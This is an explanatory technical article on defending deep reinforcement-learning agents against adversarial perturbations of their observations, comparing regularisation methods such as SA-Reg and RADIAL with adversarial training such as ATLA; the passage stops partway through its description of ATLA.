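# Regularisation versus adversarial training for robust reinforcement-learning agents: training cost, robustness and stability

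## What are these defences meant to protect against?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. At each step the agent receives information about its surroundings, picks an action and gets a number, the reward, that measures how well the action served the task. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the action. These agents have beaten champions at Go and learned to steer cars and robots, but, as with other neural networks, a small, well-chosen change to the input can produce a very different output. A simulated robot that walks well can fail because its sensor readings are off by a few hundredths. Researchers have developed two families of training methods to guard against this failure, and they differ greatly in how long training takes.

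### The agent and how it learns

The *state*, s, is the full condition of the environment at one moment. For a walking robot, it consists mainly of the positions and speeds of the joints. The *observation* is what the agent receives. In the standard simulated tasks the two are normally the same, and papers often use the words interchangeably, but an attack makes them differ.

A *policy*, π, maps what the agent observes to a probability distribution over actions, and π(a|s) is the probability of action a given s. The aim of training, as Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, define it, is a policy that maximises the expected sum of discounted rewards:

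J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ]

Here R is the reward for taking action aₜ in state sₜ and landing in sₜ₊₁, and E is the average over many runs, since both the policy and the environment can involve chance. The *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes distant rewards count for less: with γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away has about 37% of its face value. J(π) is the *nominal return*, what the agent earns when nobody interferes. (Tables of results usually give the plain sum of rewards over an episode, meaning one run from start to finish, without the discount.)

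The *value* V(s) is the agent's expected return from state s if it follows its policy, and Q(s, a) is its expected return if it first takes action a and then follows the policy. The *advantage* is the difference, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s). A positive advantage means that the action does better than the policy's average in that state, so training should make it more probable.

Most of the defences build on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), introduced by Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO first runs the current policy in the environment for a fixed number of steps and estimates the advantage of every action taken. It then makes several passes over this batch, raising the probability of actions with positive advantage and lowering that of the others. Because the batch was collected with the old policy, it becomes less reliable as the new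 policy moves away from the old one. PPO therefore clips the objective. Once the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one has moved beyond a set range, typically 0.8 to 1.2, moving it further in the favoured direction no longer improves the objective. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1, the clipped version averaged 0.82 and the unclipped version −0.39. After the update, PPO collects a fresh batch with the new policy. Because PPO constantly needs new data, researchers measure how much training an agent needs in *environment steps*, which are single interactions with the simulator or the real system.

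### An attack on what the agent sees

Walker2d is a standard test task in which the agent controls a simulated two-legged robot whose state consists of 17 numbers. Suppose that at every step an attacker can shift each of these readings up or down by at most 0.05, on a normalised scale, before they reach the agent. The attack doesn't alter the robot's actual state, but the agent chooses its next movement from the altered readings.

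Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, measured how altered observations affect an agent trained with plain PPO. Without attack, the agent earned an average reward of 4619.5 per episode. Random shifts within the limit reduced this by 3%, to 4480.0, while their most damaging attack under the same limit reduced it to 913.7. An agent can therefore tolerate random noise but remain highly vulnerable to an attack of the same size, so testing with random noise reveals little about the danger. Agents that take images as input are also vulnerable. In the video game Pong, changing each pixel by at most 1/255 of the brightness range lowered an agent's score from 21, the best possible, to −21, the worst.

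The formal model for this situation also comes from the 2020 paper. Ordinary reinforcement learning works with a Markov decision process (MDP): a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, and γ. The *state-adversarial Markov decision process*, SA-MDP, adds for each state s a set B(s) of observations that an attacker may substitute for it. With an *attack budget* ε the usual choice is

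B(s) = { x : |xᵢ − sᵢ| ≤ ε for every coordinate i }

which for Walker2d is a small box in 17 dimensions with s at its centre. The adversary is a function h that picks some h(s) from B(s). (The letter h follows Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*; the 2020 paper has ν.) One step then runs as follows:

1. The environment is in state s.
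2. The adversary replaces s with h(s) in the agent's input.
3. The agent draws an action from π(·|h(s)).
4. The environment moves on from the true state s and pays the reward that belongs to s and that action.

Let h* be the adversary that lowers the agent's return the most. Andam and colleagues write π^wc for the resulting behaviour, π^wc(·|s) = π(·|h*(s)), and J(π^wc) for the *worst-case return*. A defence is meant to raise J(π^wc) without lowering J(π) too much.

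Nobody can compute J(π^wc) exactly for a neural network of realistic size. Each attack gives an upper estimate, because a better attack might lower the return further. This happened on Ant and HalfCheetah, two other simulated walkers. An attack from the 2020 paper left the agents more or less standing still, with less than a tenth of their normal reward. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, then trained an attacker that made the agents run the wrong way and collect a large negative reward.

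That attacker relies on the fact that, when the agent's policy is fixed, finding h* in an SA-MDP is itself an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem. The adversary's action is the false observation, and its reward is the agent's reward with the sign flipped. Zhang and colleagues constructed a three-state example in which an adversary reduces the best ordinary policy to zero reward by showing the agent the wrong state each time. A policy that acts at random still earns some reward, because it ignores its observations. They also proved that in some SA-MDPs no policy based on the current observation alone is best in every state. A defence must then compromise, because protecting one state lowers the return in another.

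### How far apart are two reactions?

To make an agent less sensitive, one has to measure how much a false observation changes its behaviour. A policy outputs probabilities, so this means comparing two distributions, π(·|s) and π(·|h(s)). *Total variation distance* adds up the differences in probability over all actions, ignoring the sign, and halves the sum:

D_TV(μ, ρ) = ½ Σₐ |μ(a) − ρ(a)|

Suppose an agent turns left with probability 0.9 and right with 0.1 when it sees the true state, but left with 0.6 and right with 0.4 when it sees the altered one. The distance between the two action distributions is 0.3, on a scale from 0 (identical behaviour) to 1 (no overlap).

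The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* weighs the ratios of the probabilities instead:

D_KL(μ‖ρ) = Σₐ μ(a) log( μ(a) / ρ(a) )

In the example, the KL divergence is 0.23 with natural logarithms. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.31, so it is not a distance in the strict sense, and it has no upper limit. A walking robot's actions are continuous motor commands, which PPO typically draws from a bell curve whose mean the network supplies. Total variation is hard to calculate for most continuous distributions, but the KL divergence between two bell curves of equal width is half the squared distance between their means, with distance measured in units of that width. Total variation also never exceeds √(D_KL/2), which is 0.34 in the example, where the total variation is 0.3. A training method that reduces the KL divergence therefore also lowers this upper limit on total variation.

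### Neighbouring problems with similar names

"Robust reinforcement learning" refers to several different problems. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists five things an attacker can target: the environment, the observations, the rewards, the actions and the policy. The SA-MDP covers only attacks on observations.

Work on *robust MDPs* deals with uncertainty in the environment's dynamics. The agent sees the true state, but the transition probabilities may be the worst ones in a permitted range. This suits a robot whose limbs are heavier, or whose floor is more slippery, than in the simulator. RARL (robust adversarial reinforcement learning), which Pinto and colleagues proposed in 2017, also belongs here. Like some defences against observation attacks, it trains an agent alongside a learned opponent, but RARL's opponent acts on the environment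 directly and the agent sees the consequences correctly.

Altering an agent's dynamics and altering its observations also create different kinds of problem, as Zhang and colleagues pointed out in 2021. With a fixed opponent, a RARL agent faces an ordinary MDP with harsher dynamics. With a fixed adversary that falsifies observations, the agent faces a partially observable MDP, which is harder because the latest observation no longer determines the state, though a memory of earlier ones can help. Schott and colleagues use "adversarial training" for training against either kind of alteration, so a result under that name may concern either.

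In a *poisoning* attack, the attacker tampers with rewards or other data during training so that the agent learns a bad policy. An observation attack happens after training, when the policy's weights are fixed, and changes only the policy's input.

### Two ways to prepare an agent

A *regularisation defence* trains on data from unattacked runs and adds a robustness term, weighted by λ, to the usual loss, giving L_RL + λ·L_robust. The standard example is SA-Reg, which penalises the largest change in the action distribution that altered observations can cause within the attack budget. *Adversarial training* collects data while an adversary alters the agent's observations, so the agent learns from what happens under attack. The standard example with a learned adversary is ATLA, which trains the agent and adversary in alternation.

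The choice of defence affects how much data and computation training needs. Adversarial training can only teach an agent to withstand attacks about as strong as those it meets in training. Early versions used attacks that follow the gradient of a learned value function and take little computation, but Zhang and colleagues judged these too weak to produce a policy that survives stronger ones. ATLA therefore trains the adversary by reinforcement learning too, which requires additional trajectories. Andam and colleagues, who develop regularisation methods themselves, call regularisation generally more sample-efficient because it needs only the batch that PPO already collects. Their argument is about environment steps, and the penalty still takes computing time at every update.

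A penalty may also protect against the wrong weakness. Zhang and colleagues distinguish two kinds. An agent's network may misread a slightly altered input, for example by losing track of the ball in Pong, or its policy may be fragile even when every input is read correctly. To isolate the fragile policy, they built a small grid world where the agent uses a table of the best move for each cell instead of a neural network. The agent earns +1 at the target and −1 each time it hits a trap, and without interference it walks straight to the target. An adversary that can report any of the four neighbouring cells as the agent's position can send it into a trap repeatedly, with no limit on its losses. A policy that uses past observations copes with the same adversary.

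This example has no jagged function for a penalty to smooth. Neighbouring cells can require opposite moves, one towards the target and one away from a trap, so penalising differences between the agent's actions in those cells discourages a distinction that the task requires. The penalty is also the same for a harmless change of action as for a disastrous one, whereas a learned adversary is trained to find the changes that reduce reward the most.

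The grid example was built by hand, and a shift of one whole cell is large in such a small maze, so the example shows that this kind of weakness exists but not how common it is. For Atari games such as Pong, Zhang and colleagues think the main problem is probably how the network interprets the pixels, which would favour regularisation. The main problem is less clear for walking robots. Their input is a short list of joint readings, which leaves the network much less to misinterpret, so a fragile policy is a more plausible cause of failure.

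## How does a regularisation defence bound a policy's sensitivity?

If a false observation barely changes what an agent does, it usually can't reduce the agent's return by much. SA-Reg, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2020, is a penalty based on this idea. They derived it from an inequality that limits how much return an attack can take away. Shen, Li and colleagues independently proposed much the same penalty that year in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Robust and Smooth Policy*, but mainly to get policies that vary smoothly from state to state and generalise better.

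### From changed behaviour to lost return

An attack lowers the return in two ways. The agent takes worse actions in states it would have visited anyway, and those actions lead it into states it would otherwise have avoided. Andam and colleagues bound each effect using a general theorem about the difference in return between two policies, which Achiam, Held and colleagues proved in *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017).

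Let R_max be the largest size of any reward. Let D̄ be the total variation distance between π(·|s) and π^wc(·|s), averaged over the states that the unattacked agent visits, with less weight on later ones. In a single state, the change in action probabilities alters the expected reward by at most 2·R_max times the distance in that state. Over a whole run, discounting multiplies this by 1 + γ + γ² + …, which is 1/(1−γ). The worse actions themselves therefore cost at most

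2·R_max·D̄ / (1−γ)

The cost of ending up in the wrong states has an extra factor of γ/(1−γ), because a wrong action at one step can affect the reward at every later step:

2·γ·R_max·D̄ / (1−γ)²

The two add up to

J(π) − J(π^wc) ≤ [ 2·R_max / (1−γ)² ] · D̄

The constant in the 2020 paper was 2·[1 + γ/(1−γ)²]·R_max. As Andam and colleagues point out, the 1 in the brackets should be 1/(1−γ), because the original in effect counts the immediate loss at one step instead of at every step. With γ = 0.99 and R_max = 1, the original constant is 19,802 and the corrected one is 20,000, a difference of 1%. The original bound also used the largest distance in any state, while the corrected version uses the average. Training code can only estimate the average, since it samples states and cannot check all of them.

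Constants this large don't give a useful guarantee. With γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1 in size, every return lies between −100 and 100, so no attack can lower it by more than 200. The inequality gives a tighter limit only if D̄ is below 0.01. If an agent's chance of turning left drops from 0.9 to 0.6 in every state, D̄ is 0.3 and the limit is 6,000, thirty times the largest possible loss.

A much smaller constant wouldn't hold for every task, though. For example, an agent might earn 1 per step while it stays on a road and −1 per step forever once it leaves. Without an attack it never leaves, and its return is 100. If an attack makes it leave with a probability of 0.001 at each step, the inequality limits the loss to 20, and the actual loss is 18.2. (With a probability of 0.0001 the loss is 1.9804, slightly more than the 1.9802 that the original constant permits, so the slip did make the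 2020 inequality false.) In most tasks, mistakes do less lasting damage. A walking robot can often recover from a bad step, which the inequality doesn't account for.

SA-Reg therefore uses the inequality only to decide what to penalise. Andam and colleagues explain that earlier work mostly kept the constants out of the training loss, because weighting the penalty so heavily would interfere with learning the task. Zhang and colleagues tried weights between 0.003 and 1. A lower penalty means a less sensitive policy, but it does not guarantee the trained agent's return.

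### One update, step by step

For continuous motor commands, SA-Reg penalises the KL divergence instead of the total variation distance. Let μᵢ(s) be the mean that the network supplies for motor command i. The standard deviations σᵢ are separate parameters that don't depend on the state, so a false observation s̃ can shift the curves but can't widen them. The divergence is then

D_KL = ½ · Σᵢ ( μᵢ(s̃) − μᵢ(s) )² / σᵢ²

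and SA-Reg takes its largest value over all s̃ in B(s).

Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, reimplemented SA-Reg on top of PPO. Training goes through these steps:

1. PPO runs the current policy without any attack and estimates the advantages, as usual.
2. It draws a small batch of states from this data, for example 64.
3. For each state in the batch, a solver estimates the largest KL divergence that an observation within the budget can cause.
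4. The code adds up these values, multiplies the sum by λ and adds it to PPO's clipped loss. A gradient step on the policy network then lowers the total.
5. The value network trains on its ordinary loss, without a penalty.

PPO repeats steps 2 to 5 several times on the same data before it collects more.

Take a robot with one motor. For the true observation the network outputs a mean of 0.50, and the standard deviation is 0.3. Suppose the solver finds that no observation within the budget can push the mean below 0.38 or above 0.59. The lower end is further away, at a distance of 0.12, so the KL divergence is at most

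0.12² / (2 × 0.3²) = 0.0144 / 0.18 = 0.08

With λ = 0.1, this state adds 0.008 to the loss. The gradient step changes the network's weights to move the lower end closer to the mean. If the lower end moved from 0.38 to 0.42, the divergence on that side would fall to 0.036. The upper end, at a distance of 0.09, would then have the larger divergence, 0.045, and further steps would reduce that divergence.

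A KL divergence of 0.08 corresponds to a total variation distance of about 0.16, a typical gap between the penalty and a guarantee. Guaranteeing a distance below 0.01 would require a KL divergence below 0.0002. The mean could then move by no more than 0.006 in response to any false observation, a twentieth of its shift in the example.

The penalty also depends on how much the agent explores. Because the formula divides by σ², halving the standard deviation from 0.3 to 0.15 quadruples the penalty for the same shift of 0.12. The penalty for a given shift can therefore change during training even if λ is fixed.

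The inequality averages over the states that the updated policy would visit, but the procedure uses a batch of states that the old policy visited. Andam and colleagues show that correcting this small mismatch requires an extra term proportional to the distance between the old and new policies. SA-Reg omits this term because PPO's clipping already discourages large policy changes.

### Three ways to find the worst observation

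Step 3 requires finding the observation in the box B(s) that changes the agent's action distribution the most. Gradient ascent cannot start at s. The divergence there is zero, its lowest possible value, so the gradient is also zero and gives no direction.

**Convex relaxation** replaces the search with a calculation of lower and upper bounds on the network's output that hold for every observation in the box. The simplest form, interval bound propagation, passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. If a neuron computes 2x₁ − x₂ and each input can vary by 0.05 in either direction, the result can vary by 2 × 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.15 in either direction. Doing this for every neuron, layer by layer, gives a range for each motor command, like the 0.38 to 0.59 in the example.

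These ranges can be wider than necessary. Suppose two neurons both output x, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The true result is always zero, but interval propagation treats the two as independent and gives a range of ±0.10. Methods such as CROWN give tighter ranges by tracking how each neuron depends on the input, but require more computation. With several motors, the formula can also overestimate because it takes the worse end of each motor's range separately and adds up the results, and there may be no single false observation that pushes all the motors to their worst ends at once.

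Since convex relaxation never underestimates the divergence, a low penalty proves that the policy is insensitive around the sampled states. Zhang and colleagues note that, with an efficient relaxation, computing the bound takes only a constant factor longer than running the network normally.

**Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD)** does search for a bad observation, and adds random noise to get away from the flat starting point. Each of its K steps has the form

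s̃ₖ₊₁ = proj( s̃ₖ + η·∇D(s̃ₖ) + √(2η/β)·ζ )

where D is the divergence, η = ε/K the step size, ζ random noise and β a parameter that controls the amount of noise. The function proj moves any reading that has left the box back to its edge. SGLD returns an observation that really does cause the divergence it reports, but there may be a worse one that it missed.

Andam and colleagues found a bug in this noise term in the original SA-Reg code. Judging by their account, the code multiplies the noise by the step size once too often. The effect is greatest early in training, when SA-Reg uses a very small budget and therefore a very small step size. At 1% of the final budget, the noise should be a tenth of its final size, because it scales with the square root of the step size, but the extra factor reduces it to a thousandth. SGLD then behaves almost like plain gradient ascent, which can't leave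 its starting point, so the penalty for that state is close to zero however sensitive the policy is.

Later projects inherited the bug. The code for WocaR-RL, a defence that estimates worst-case value with an extra network, builds on the code for ATLA, which builds on the SA-Reg code. Comparisons that use this SGLD solver for their SA-PPO baseline may therefore underrate SA-PPO.

Andam and colleagues added **power iteration** as a solver. It comes from virtual adversarial training, a supervised-learning method that Shen and colleagues had also used. The solver first moves a tiny distance from s in a random direction, because the gradient at s is zero. It computes the gradient at the new point and keeps only the sign of each coordinate, which gives a new direction. After one or more rounds, it takes a full step of size ε in the latest direction and measures the divergence there.

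This works because, close to s, the divergence is shaped like a bowl that rises more steeply in some directions than in others. At a random point near the bottom, the gradient points more towards the steep directions, so even one round gives a good estimate of where the divergence rises fastest. The method assumes that the bowl keeps roughly the same shape out to a distance of ε, which becomes less certain as ε grows.

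Andam and colleagues compared the three solvers during a training run that used convex relaxation to compute the penalty. Ten steps of SGLD gave far lower estimates than convex relaxation, while a single step of power iteration came closer. Both searches can only underestimate the true maximum and convex relaxation can only overestimate it, so the true value lies between their estimates. Power iteration found larger divergences than SGLD, so at least part of the gap between SGLD and convex relaxation came from SGLD's underestimation. The rest could come from further underestimation by SGLD, overestimation by convex relaxation, or both.

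A more accurate solver needn't produce a more robust agent. In the PPO experiments of Zhang and colleagues, agents trained with SGLD kept more reward under the strongest attack than those trained with convex relaxation, scoring 2468 against 2076 on Walker2d and 6074 against 4690 on Humanoid, a simulated human body whose state has 376 numbers. This is weak evidence for SGLD, because each figure comes from a single agent whose reward varied widely between episodes. But these agents probably came from the code with the bug, and if so, SGLD helped despite it. Overestimates may also do some harm, because they make the penalty suppress reactions that no attack within the budget could exploit.

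### Raising the budget gradually

SA-Reg increases the attack budget, ε, gradually during training. In Andam and colleagues' HalfCheetah configuration, ε rises linearly from 0 to 0.15.

An agent can reduce the penalty to zero by ignoring its observations. Its return is then the same with or without an attack, so the inequality holds. Both returns may still be low, because the inequality limits only the gap between them. Early in training, before the policy has learned anything useful, a strong penalty could push it towards this solution. Starting with a small budget lets the agent first learn to use its observations and later learn to do so more smoothly.

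For small changes, the penalty grows roughly with the square of the budget ε, because the shift in the mean is roughly proportional to ε and the KL divergence is proportional to the square of that shift. In the one-motor example, a tenth of the budget would allow the mean to fall by about 0.012 instead of 0.12, and the divergence would be 0.0008 instead of 0.08. If ε increases linearly during training, the penalty is therefore about 1% of its eventual value a tenth of the way through the schedule and about a quarter of it halfway through.

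### RADIAL: a pessimistic version of the training loss

In the example, SA-Reg adds a penalty of 0.08 whether the shifted action would make the robot fall or make no difference. RADIAL, introduced in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), takes the consequences into account. It trains the agent to limit how high its ordinary training loss could rise if its observations were false.

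For PPO, the calculation starts from the actions in the batch and their advantages A. A false observation does the most harm if it makes good actions improbable and bad ones probable, so RADIAL defines a worst-case probability π̂:

- If A ≥ 0, π̂(a|s) is the lowest probability of a for any observation in B(s).
- If A < 0, π̂(a|s) is the highest probability of a for any observation in B(s).

It then puts π̂ in place of the current policy in PPO's clipped loss. With r̂ = π̂(a|s) / π_old(a|s), the ratio of the worst-case probability to the old policy's probability, the loss is

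L_RADIAL = −E[ min( r̂·A, clip(r̂, 0.8, 1.2)·A ) ]

PPO's loss never falls when a good action becomes less probable or a bad one more probable. L_RADIAL is therefore at least as high as the ordinary loss under any false observation within the budget.

For a bell curve, the probability density of an action depends on its distance from the mean. RADIAL uses interval bound propagation to find the range of possible means, then picks the mean furthest from a good action or nearest to a bad one. The robot in the earlier example has a mean of 0.50, a range of 0.38 to 0.59 and a standard deviation of 0.3, and in this case it took the action 0.70. If the current policy still equals the old one, the ratio of the action's density under the current policy to its density under the old one is normally 1. If the action was good, with an advantage of 1, the worst mean is 0.38, which lowers the ratio to 0.71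 and raises the loss from −1 to −0.71. If the action was bad, with an advantage of −1, the worst mean is 0.59, which raises the ratio to 1.17 and the loss from 1 to 1.17.

With an advantage of 0.01 instead of 1, the increase for the good action would be 0.003 instead of 0.29. RADIAL therefore gives more weight to states where a change of action matters. When a good action's ratio is below 0.8, clipping doesn't stop the gradient from raising the worst-case probability, because the unclipped value is smaller.

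The full loss is κ·L_PPO + (1−κ)·L_RADIAL, where κ lies between 0 and 1. Dividing by κ gives the usual PPO loss plus a penalty with weight λ = (1−κ)/κ, so κ = 0.5 corresponds to λ = 1.

Andam and colleagues report that the published RADIAL code uses a different formula from the one in the paper. The code takes the minimum over six terms, built from the lowest, highest and unaltered ratios, each with and without clipping. If the bounds are correct, the two formulas give the same result, because the smallest term always comes from the lowest ratio for a good action and from the highest ratio for a bad one. This discrepancy is therefore much less serious than the SGLD bug.

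RADIAL's derivation concerns the training loss, and a low training loss doesn't directly limit the return lost under attack. Andam and colleagues closed this gap with the same theorem they had used for SA-Reg:

J(π) − J(π^wc) ≤ −E[A(s, a)] / (1−γ) + [ 2γ·A_max / (1−γ)² ] · D̄

The average E[A(s, a)] is over the states that the unattacked agent visits and the actions that the attacked agent would take there. A_max is the largest absolute advantage. The E[A(s, a)] term is RADIAL's loss without the clipping, and D̄ is the distance that SA-Reg penalises, so the inequality gives a reason for using both penalties together. The constant in front of D̄ is again very large, at 19,800 times A_max for γ = 0.99.

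The inequality also shows that RADIAL's loss on its own doesn't account for errors that build up over many steps. An advantage measures how much expected return the agent loses by taking one wrong action and then behaving normally. But an attacker who alters every observation can make the agent take one slightly bad action after another, until it reaches a state from which it can't recover. D̄ accounts for this drift crudely.

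### Agents that always pick the best-looking action

Many agents don't draw their actions at random. A *deep Q-network* (DQN), the usual choice for Atari games, estimates the value Q(s, a) of every available action and picks the highest. The total variation distance between two such choices is 0 if the action stays the same and 1 if it changes. It has no slope for training to follow, so Zhang and colleagues used the Q-values themselves. If a* is the action that the network prefers when it gets the true observation, the penalty is

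max( max over s̃ in B(s) and a ≠ a* of [ Q(s̃, a) − Q(s̃, a*) ], −c )

This is the largest lead over a* that a false observation can give to another action. When a* leads by at least the small margin c for every observation in the box, the penalty stops falling and no longer affects training. The task resembles robust image classification with a* as the correct label, except that the label comes from the network rather than the data. The penalty therefore protects the agent's current choice even when that choice is poor.

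(For agents trained with deep deterministic policy gradient, DDPG, which output one exact motor command, Zhang and colleagues imagined a little random noise around the command. The total variation distance is then roughly proportional to the distance between the two commands, and the penalty uses that.)

Oikarinen and colleagues use a different penalty for DQN than for PPO. For each action y other than the chosen action a, they multiply two quantities. The first is the difference in value, Q(s, a) − Q(s, y), or zero if y is the better action. The second is the amount by which y's upper bound exceeds a's lower bound, plus a safety margin of half the difference in value.

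Suppose the agent chooses *left*, which has a value of 5.0 and a lower bound of 4.4. The action *right* has a value of 4.0 and an upper bound of 4.6, and *stay* has a value of 4.9 and an upper bound of 5.4. An attack might cause a switch to either of the other actions, but switching to *stay* would do little harm because its value is only 0.1 lower. RADIAL's penalty is 1.0 × (0.2 + 0.5) = 0.70 for *right* and 0.1 × (1.0 + 0.05) = 0.105 for *stay*. Zhang and colleagues' penalty, calculated from the same bounds, would be 1.0, all of it from *stay*.

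With convex relaxation, either penalty can lead to a proof of robustness. If the chosen action's lower bound is above every other action's upper bound, no attack within the budget can change the agent's choice in that state. Zhang and colleagues measured how often this held for their DQN agents when each pixel could change by up to 1/255. They certified 100% of actions in Pong and Freeway, 98.4% in BankHeist and 47.5% in RoadRunner. An agent trained with a gradient search instead of convex relaxation also kept a perfect score in Pong under a ten-step attack, but none of its actions could be certified. Bounds on a network are often loose unless training tightens them, so a missing certificate doesn't mean that an attack exists.

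In Pong, the certificates cover every frame of the games played, so no attack within the budget can change the scores of those games. If even one action lacks a certificate, an attack may send the agent into states that nobody has checked. For a walking robot, convex relaxation can limit how much each motor command changes, but it can't rule out a change. Small changes at every step add up over an episode, and their effect depends on the robot's physics, which the bounds on the network don't account for.

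## How does training against a learned adversary work?

Adversarial training accounts for the physics that a penalty on the network's output leaves out. If an attack during training makes the robot fall, the robot loses reward, and PPO makes the actions that led to the fall less likely. How well this works depends on how strong the adversary is.

### Early attempts with gradient attacks

The idea comes from image classification, where training on attacked images is a standard defence. Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, tried it on Pong. Behzadan and Munir (2017), in *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger*, tried it on several Atari games. Both pairs put attacked frames into the replay buffer, the store of past experience from which a DQN learns. Kos and Song used the *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM), which uses a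 single gradient calculation to find whether raising or lowering each pixel does more harm, then moves every pixel by ε in the more harmful direction. According to Zhang and colleagues, Behzadan and Munir raised the Pong score under attack from −21 to −5 and found that the agent had trouble adapting to the attacks during training.

Pattanaik, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, took several gradient steps instead of one and used a learned value function to guide them. This type of attack searches for a false observation s̃ that minimises Q(s, π(s̃)), the value of taking action π(s̃) in the true state s, where π(s̃) is the action the agent takes when it sees s̃. The original formula mistakenly evaluated the action in the false state, and Zhang and colleagues found that the attack worked better after they corrected this.

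In 2020 they also trained PPO agents with a value-function attack on half or all of the training steps. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the nominal return was 174 with half of the steps under attack and 6 with all of them, compared with 3168 for plain PPO. On Walker2d, the returns were −11 and −113, compared with 4620. These PPO agents had not learned to walk. DQN agents trained with half of their frames under attack did learn to play, but a ten-step attack still reduced their score in Pong to −21. In BankHeist, they scored 9 under the same attack, compared with 56 for an undefended agent.

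The PPO experiment put the method at a disadvantage. PPO learns V(s) but not Q(s, a), so the attack searched for the false observation s̃ with the lowest V(s̃). Zhang and colleagues explain that this is the wrong target because V(s̃) measures how bad it would be to be in s̃, when the robot is actually in a different state. An attack that makes a robot appear to be falling does no harm if the robot's response happens to suit its true position.

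The collapse wasn't inevitable. When Zhang and colleagues again trained agents against a value-function attack in 2021, the agent with median robustness out of 21 scored 2755 on Hopper and 4058 on Walker2d without attack. Under the strongest of six attacks, it scored only 291 and 733, less than plain PPO's 636 and 1086. The training helped on HalfCheetah, where the agent scored 447 under attack and plain PPO scored −660. Early adversarial training therefore had a more consistent problem than collapse, which was that it gave little protection against attacks stronger than those used in training.

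### Why an attack has to plan ahead

Even a perfect value function makes for a short-sighted attack, because Q(s, a) leaves out any interference after action a.

Suppose a delivery robot can take one of two streets. Without interference, its return is 10 on Main Street and 8 on Side Street. An adversary can reduce the return to 2 on Main Street, but only to 6 on Side Street. An attack based on Q steers the robot into Side Street, because 8 is less than 10, and the robot ends up with 6. The strongest adversary lets the robot take Main Street as planned and attacks it there, which reduces the return to 2.

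*Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) uses small examples of this kind to prove that several common attacks can miss the strongest adversary. One of these attacks looks for the false observation that most changes the action distribution, the same change that SA-Reg penalises. Like SA-Reg, it treats each state separately and ignores where the changed action leads.

### A policy that fails without any network error

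In Zhang and colleagues' grid world, such planning defeats an agent that doesn't use a neural network. They computed the agent's table of best moves with policy iteration, an exact method, so the table contains no approximation errors. The adversary can shift the agent's reported position by one cell. It earns +1 when the agent hits a trap and −1 when the agent reaches the target.

Suppose the agent stands just to the right of a trap, and the best move from the cell above the agent is left, towards the target. If the adversary reports that the agent is in that upper cell, the agent moves left into the trap. The run ends only when the agent reaches the target, so the adversary can then send the agent into a trap again.

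Zhang and colleagues give the agent's reward under this attack as minus infinity, which is the undiscounted sum of an endless series of −1s. The discounted return is finite. With their γ of 0.9, an agent that hit a trap at every step would lose at most 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, and one that hit a trap at every second step would lose at most about 5.3.

They also looked for signs of this weakness in a real control task, Hopper. They trained SA-PPO agents with larger and larger penalty weights, but none became as robust as the ATLA agents. At a weight of 1.0, the nominal return was down to 1436, compared with 3705 for the SA-PPO agent in their main comparison. They computed the penalty with convex relaxation, so the bug in SA-Reg's SGLD solver can't explain the result. The comparison was not quite even, though, because the ATLA agents trained for 5 million environment steps and the SA-PPO agents for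 2 million. It also covers only one robot.

### The adversary's decision problem

Finding the strongest adversary against a fixed agent is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem because the adversary can treat the agent as part of the environment. Zhang and colleagues write it as an MDP with the same states and the same discount factor as the original task. If the adversary shows the agent an observation x from B(s), the probability of moving from s to s′ is

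p̂(s′|s, x) = Σₐ π(a|x) · p(s′|s, a)

where p(s′|s, a) is the original probability of reaching s′ after action a. For example, suppose that turning right leads into a pit. An agent that turns right with probability 0.1 when it sees the true state and 0.4 when it sees a certain false observation gives the adversary a choice between a 10% and a 40% chance of a fall.

Several of the agent's actions might lead from s to the same s′ with different rewards, so the formal definition of the adversary's reward averages over them before reversing the sign:

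R̂(s, x, s′) = − [ Σₐ π(a|x) · p(s′|s, a) · R(s, a, s′) ] / [ Σₐ π(a|x) · p(s′|s, a) ]

In training, the code just negates the agent's reward at that step. The definition also gives a large negative reward to any observation outside B(s), so the best policy never uses one.

Under mild conditions, every MDP has a best policy that needs no memory or randomness. The strongest adversary against a fixed agent therefore exists, and it can be a deterministic function of the true state. Any reinforcement-learning algorithm can search for it. Because the algorithm maximises total reward over many steps, it can learn to leave the delivery robot alone until the robot has turned into Main Street. The algorithm doesn't need access to the agent's weights or gradients, because it only has to run the agent and record what happens.

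For a walking robot, the adversary is a neural network that takes the true state and outputs a perturbation Δ with one number per sensor reading. The code adds Δ to the state and clips each reading to within ε of its true value, so the large negative reward is unnecessary. The mathematical result guarantees the worst case only for an exact solution. A trained network only approximates that solution, so Zhang and colleagues put "optimal" in quotation marks when they describe their attack.

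### ATLA, step by step

An adversary trained against one version of the agent becomes outdated as the agent learns. The aim is to find the policy with the highest worst-case return, J(π^wc), and ATLA approaches this by updating the adversary and the agent in turn:

1. The agent runs in the environment with its weights frozen, while the adversary alters its observations. For each step, the code records the true state, the perturbation Δ, the reward with its sign reversed and the next true state.
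2. PPO updates the adversary on this batch.
3. The agent runs again, now against the updated adversary, whose weights are frozen. The code records the false observation, the agent's action, the reward and the next false observation.
4. PPO updates the agent on this second batch, using the same clipped loss as in ordinary training.

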